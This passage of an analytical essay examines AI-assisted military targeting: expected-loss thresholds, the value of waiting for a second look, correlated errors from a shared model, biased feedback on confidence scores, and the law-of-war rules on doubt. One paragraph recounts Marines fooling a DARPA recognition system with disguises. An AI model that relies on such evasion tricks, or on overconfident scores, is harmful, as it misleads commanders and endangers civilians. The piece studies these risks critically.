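A commander can often wait and look again before deciding. Arrow and Fisher analysed this kind of choice for land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). An owner who preserves a valley this year can still develop it next year, but can't restore it once it is developed. The OECD defines "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the action is irreversible and the decision maker can learn something by waiting.

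Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model with two periods. Let A and B be the future benefits of acting and of not acting, both uncertain now but known later, and let E stand for the expected value. Then:

value of the information = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B]) ≥ 0

The first term is the expected benefit if the owner learns the facts and then picks the better option. The second is the expected benefit if the owner must choose now, based on average outcomes. The difference is never negative, because the owner can always ignore the information. Waiting can still be the wrong choice if the harm from delay exceeds the benefit of the information.

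In the launcher example, suppose a drone could reach the object in an hour and identify it with certainty, but a real launcher has a 70 percent chance of leaving first. The expected loss from waiting is then p × 0.7, because the only possible error is losing a real launcher.

| Choice | Expected loss if p were 0.97 | Expected loss at the true p of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Strike now | 0.57 | 3.80 |
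| Never strike | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Wait for the drone | 0.68 | 0.56 |

A commander who believes the model's confidence score will strike at once, although waiting is the best choice. A second look can prevent at most the loss the commander expects from a wrong strike, which is 0.57 at a confidence of 0.97 and only 0.019 at 0.999. Skipping the second look makes sense when a high score is accurate, but an overconfident model also gives the commander a reason to skip it when it is badly needed.

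If m is the chance that a real target escapes during the wait, striking at once is better than waiting only if:

p > L_w / (L_w + m × L_m)

With m at 0.7, the threshold is 0.964. With m at 0.2, it is 0.990, so even an accurate confidence of 0.97 would not justify an immediate strike. Buildings don't move, so for most fixed targets m is close to zero and the threshold is close to 1. This is a strong argument for rechecking sites such as the one in Minab before a strike, although equipment or people inside may leave.

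The second look must also provide new information, so another score from the same detector at the same angle adds little. A person who has only seconds to approve a strike can't look again. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

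### Many strikes with one model

Even a low error rate makes some wrong strikes nearly certain in a large campaign. If each of n strikes has an independent probability e of being wrong, then:

probability of at least one wrong strike = 1 − (1 − e)^n

With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 strikes, the probability of at least one error is 63 percent for 1,000 strikes and almost 100 percent for the 13,500 US strikes in Iran.

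Errors are not independent if every unit uses the same model. Suppose that 1,000 strikes include 10 wrong ones on average. If the errors come from many analysts who work separately, the number of wrong strikes will almost always be below 20. A shared model could have the same average but a 10 percent chance of containing a flaw that causes 100 wrong strikes, and a 90 percent chance of causing none.

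Shared errors also weaken cross-checks. Two units that identify the same launcher with the same detector have not confirmed each other's result. Using a different model helps only partly, because Kelly and colleagues found that models from different companies tended to fail on the same visual questions.

An opponent can exploit a shared weakness too. Crootof recounts a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which eight Marines got past a system trained to recognise Marines. One imitated a fir tree, while others somersaulted or crouched under a cardboard box. If every unit used that system, the same tricks would probably work against all of them.

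One advantage of a shared model is that developers can correct a flaw everywhere at once. If a bank's software wrongly blocks payments, the bank can fix the software and release the payments. But correcting a targeting model only prevents future errors, so the harm depends on how many strikes happen before someone finds the flaw. At the Iran campaign's pace of about 340 targets a day, a flaw that makes 2 percent of strikes wrong and takes ten days to find would cause about 68 wrong strikes.

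*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* proposes a remedy based on the "error budget" in software engineering, under which a company stops releasing new versions when a service fails more often than an agreed limit. Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would trigger a suspension of the targeting system in comparable missions until an independent review had examined the data and the approval process. In the example above, a suspension after five days would halve the number of wrong strikes. But a suspension could do harm if the system had been preventing more errors than it caused, and the rule would work only if somebody collected the evidence of civilian harm.

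### Why experience does not correct the scores

A military that strikes an object labelled "launcher, 0.97" may never find out what the object was. Without that feedback, it cannot adjust later confidence scores as a weather forecaster can after predicting a 90 percent chance of rain and seeing whether it rained.

The strike outcomes an army does learn about can be misleading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an army strikes 100 objects that its detector identified as launchers with a score of 0.97, and that 80 are launchers and 20 are trucks. Launchers leave distinctive wreckage, so analysts confirm 60 of the 80. They discover only 2 of the 20 errors, because burnt trucks attract little attention. Of the 62 strikes with a known outcome, 60, or about 97 percent, were correct. The records therefore appear to confirm the score, although the detector was right only 80 percent of the time.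 Developers who recalibrated the detector on these records would leave it as overconfident as before.

If nobody strikes an object, the army may never learn what it was. For example, a detector may give an object a score of 0.60, the commander holds fire, and the object drives away unidentified. Similarly, a bank never learns whether the loan applicants it rejects would have repaid, but it can lend to a few of them at random to find out. An army can't fire at doubtful objects at random, but it could send drones to examine a random sample of them if commanders were willing to spare the drones.

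Armed forces have also put less effort into learning from mistakes that harm civilians than from other failures. RAND wrote in 2022 that the Pentagon used lessons from its successes and failures against enemy forces in its planning, but had no organisation or staff dedicated to doing the same for civilian harm. RAND recommended an approach like the US Air Force's safety investigations, which don't aim to punish anyone and whose findings are used directly in mission preparation.

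*U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures*, an independent assessment, found that people sometimes treat work done after a strike as less important than prevention, although it helps forces learn to prevent future mistakes. Basic records can also be poor. Small Wars Journal reported that NATO's monthly data on airstrikes in Afghanistan became increasingly inconsistent, with large discrepancies between US, United Nations and media figures.

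### Legal rules on doubt

The law of war has its own rules for uncertain targets. The main ones are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that binds 174 states:

- Article 50 requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about that person's status.
- Article 52 covers objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as schools, houses and places of worship. In case of doubt, attackers must presume that the object is not in military use.
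- Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is military. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it is not.

Articles 50 and 52 favour holding fire when there is doubt, so in effect they treat a wrong strike as the worse error. Article 57 adds a duty to check again where feasible, which gives legal weight to waiting.

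The United States has not joined the treaty, though it accepts some of these rules as customary law. The US military's law of war manual used to deny that customary law contained a presumption of civilian status. *The Civilian Presumption Misnomer*, Nasu and Watts's critique of the current wording, cites the old manual's objection that such a presumption would require more certainty than is realistic in combat.

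Under the manual as revised in 2023, commanders are to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military targets. But commanders may attack despite "some doubt" if they act in good faith and take feasible precautions to verify the target. The U.S. Department of Defense said that the law does not stop commanders from acting "at the speed of relevance".

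Michael Schmitt, a professor of international law, supports the revision in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023). He argues that the treaty's drafters never intended every doubt to rule out an attack. He also concedes that the word "presumption" might make some troops too cautious.

### How much doubt is too much

The treaty doesn't say how much doubt rules out an attack. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, trace the question through the drafting conference, which left it unsettled. Belgium and the United Kingdom had proposed presuming that a person was a civilian until there were reasonable grounds to suppose that the person was about to commit a hostile act, but the conference rejected this wording. Later standards vary:

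| Source | Standard |
|---|---|
| British military manual | Only "substantial doubt" protects the person, and the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect troops |
| US rules of engagement in Iraq | "Reasonable certainty" that the target is legitimate |
| US policy for counterterrorism strikes outside active war zones, 2013 | "Near certainty" about the target and that no civilians will be harmed |
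| Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal, 2003 | No attack if it is not reasonable to believe that the target is a combatant |

The two American standards reflect policy as well as law, and policy can be stricter than the law. The International Committee of the Red Cross says the acceptable level of doubt depends on the available intelligence, the urgency, and the harm an error would cause to troops and civilians.

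Schmitt and Schauss also argue against a fixed threshold. In their view, the more valuable the target, the more uncertainty an attacker may accept. They express this as an inequality, in which V is the military value of the intended effect and H is the harm if the target turns out to be civilian:

V × probability of the effect > H × probability of the harm

The probability of the effect combines the chances that the identification is right, that the weapon destroys the target and that its destruction has the intended effect. If only the identification is uncertain, the inequality becomes p × V > (1 − p) × H, which is the threshold rule with H in place of L_w and V in place of L_m. If killing a commander has only an even chance of disrupting his force, that uncertainty halves the expected value of a correct strike. When H is 19 times V, the threshold then rises from 0.95 to 0.974. Schmitt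 and Schauss warn against using the inequality to calculate real decisions, because nobody can put exact numbers on these values.

One weakness of pure balancing is that a very valuable target can make the threshold very low. If V is nine times H, the threshold is 0.10, so an attacker could kill a man who is nine times as likely to be a civilian as a fighter. Schmitt and Schauss accept that an attack can't rest on speculation, but it is unclear whether a probability of 0.10 would count as speculation.

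In *Killing in the Fog of War*, Haque (2012) sets a firmer minimum, arguing that a soldier may not intentionally kill anyone without reasonably believing that the person is a combatant. He holds that the certainty required above that minimum depends on the harm each kind of error would cause and on the moral principle that killing an innocent person is worse than failing to stop somebody who may kill. A reasonable belief might be enough to attack an insurgent leader if there is no chance to gather more evidence, but the attacker might need to be nearly certain before attacking a member of the group who does minor office work.

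Another legal scholar, Geoffrey Corn, proposes tiers of required evidence, borrowed from US constitutional law on searches. The requirement is lowest for enemy troops and military equipment, higher for buildings that normally have civilian uses, and highest for civilians thought to be taking part in the fighting. Even for these civilians, Corn would require only that they are more likely than not to be taking part, roughly a probability above 0.5. A commander who thought a wrong strike was 19 times as bad as a missed target would need a probability of 0.95 to justify striking.

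All these approaches judge attackers by the information they had, which is a problem if that information includes an overconfident score. A commander who trusts a score of 0.97 in good faith might appear to have acted reasonably, even if one in five objects with that score is civilian. Whether that trust was reasonable should depend partly on whether anybody had compared such scores with the truth. *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* (Andersin, 2025) concludes that commanders need to understand these systems better and take enough time to verify the targets the systems generate.

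### When holding fire is also irreversible

A missed target can be worse than a wrong strike, although the launcher example assumed the opposite with its ratio of 19 to 1. Suppose an air-defence crew sees a radar track that is either a missile that would kill 100 people or a friendly jet with two people aboard. If each death counts equally, L_w is 2, L_m is 100 and the threshold is about 0.02. A crew that held fire below 0.95 would not shoot at a track with a 90 percent chance of being a missile. Waiting may not help either, because the missile could land within a minute.

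Missing a launcher does little harm if the army can find it again the next day. But if the launcher is about to fire on a town, people may die, and the decision to hold fire is then as irreversible as a wrong strike.

This objection refutes the claim that a wrong strike is always the worse error, but not the threshold rule that gives the figure of 0.02. Calibration also still matters. Suppose the software gives the radar track a 0.10 probability of being a missile when the true probability is 0.001. The crew fires because 0.10 is above the threshold, but firing has an expected loss of about 2, compared with only 0.1 for holding fire. Such overconfidence is a danger where friendly flights greatly outnumber missiles, as they did around the Patriot batteries in 2003.

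A different reply is Haque's moral asymmetry, which holds that killing an innocent person is worse than failing to save one. If this is right, the two people in the jet should count for more than two of the 100 on the ground. That would raise the threshold, but the asymmetry would have to be enormous to raise it from 0.02 to 0.95. Schmitt and Schauss reject this approach because it brings ideas from outside the law into a legal test.

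Whether a wrong strike is a worse error than wrongly holding fire therefore depends on the target. The case that it is worse is strong for a building that will still be there tomorrow or a low-ranking suspect at home with his family, but weak for an object that may be a missile seconds from impact.

### Comparing models with people

People also make fatal mistakes. CNA, a research organisation that works for the US military, found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan. In one case, troops mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for men with weapons. In another, a sniper mistook a farmer in a ditch for a fighter. If a model made fewer such errors than people do, refusing to use it could also lead to deaths that cannot be undone.

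CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* sorts more than 2,000 incidents into 12 pathways to civilian harm and argues that AI is best at specific, well-defined problems. For example, a detector that searched a wider area than a drone's video covers might have found the children in the 2021 strike. CNA also says that no solution will eliminate the risk to civilians.

Human performance is the right standard, but the Afghan figure measures the share of casualties that misidentification caused. It isn't comparable with a detector's error rate because it doesn't measure how often people misidentify what they see.

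Comparing accuracy alone would also be incomplete, because a more accurate model can lead to a far worse result if it is overconfident. Suppose that analysts label 100 objects as launchers and are right about 80 of them. They know how often they are right, so they report a confidence of 0.80. With a threshold of 0.95, the commander holds fire and the loss is 80, one for each missed launcher. A model labels another 100 objects and is right about 85, but reports a confidence of 0.97 for each. The commander strikes them all, and the loss from the 15 errors is 285 (15 × 19).

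People are often overconfident too. Crootof attributes the misidentifications in the 2015 and 2021 strikes in Afghanistan partly to confirmation bias, people's tendency to read ambiguous information as support for what they already believe. A fair test would compare how many errors people make with and without the model's help, at the level of confidence that leads to a strike.

### Blaming institutions rather than models

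Some commentators think the model's quality matters less than the organisation that uses it. Crootof argues that the main problem is a deeply flawed process for selecting targets, whether or not it includes AI. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, partly by using AI tools, and then hired about 166 people to work on the problem. Crootof says Hegseth's Pentagon later scrapped the policies and eliminated the jobs.

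Larry Lewis, who has studied civilian harm for CNA, makes a similar argument about earlier wars in PBS's *How negligence, systemic issues lead to civilian casualties from U.S. airstrikes*. He says the US military has procedures to protect civilians, but unexamined assumptions and systemic problems weaken them, so the same patterns recur. On this view, a better-calibrated confidence score would achieve little, as the warnings reportedly bypassed before the Minab strike suggest.

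Crootof also points out that the law provides weak incentives to avoid mistakes. Nobody is criminally liable for a mistaken attack unless they acted wilfully, and victims have no guarantee of compensation. A commander's loss from a wrong strike may therefore be much smaller than the loss to the people it harms. A commander who treats a wrong strike as only 4 times as bad as a missed target will strike at 0.80 confidence instead of 0.95, even with a perfectly calibrated model. Crootof proposes compensating victims, partly to give institutions a stronger reason to avoid mistakes. Armed forces already have one such reason, as Crootof cites research which found that special operations missions succeeded more often as their rate of civilian harm fell.

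Calibration still matters under the institutional explanation. Even a careful commander will strike the wrong objects if the detector gives a score of 0.97 to objects when only 80 percent of them are launchers. Crootof also accepts that AI can spread the effects of bad data at unprecedented speed and scale. The institution decides whether anyone checks a model's scores before commanders rely on them.

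US rules on testing autonomous weapons appear to leave out software that only recommends targets. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* reports that, as of July 2026, a House committee's defence bill would address this gap by extending the Pentagon's AI policy to systems that influence target development and recommendations to attack. The bill would not automatically suspend a system after a serious incident.
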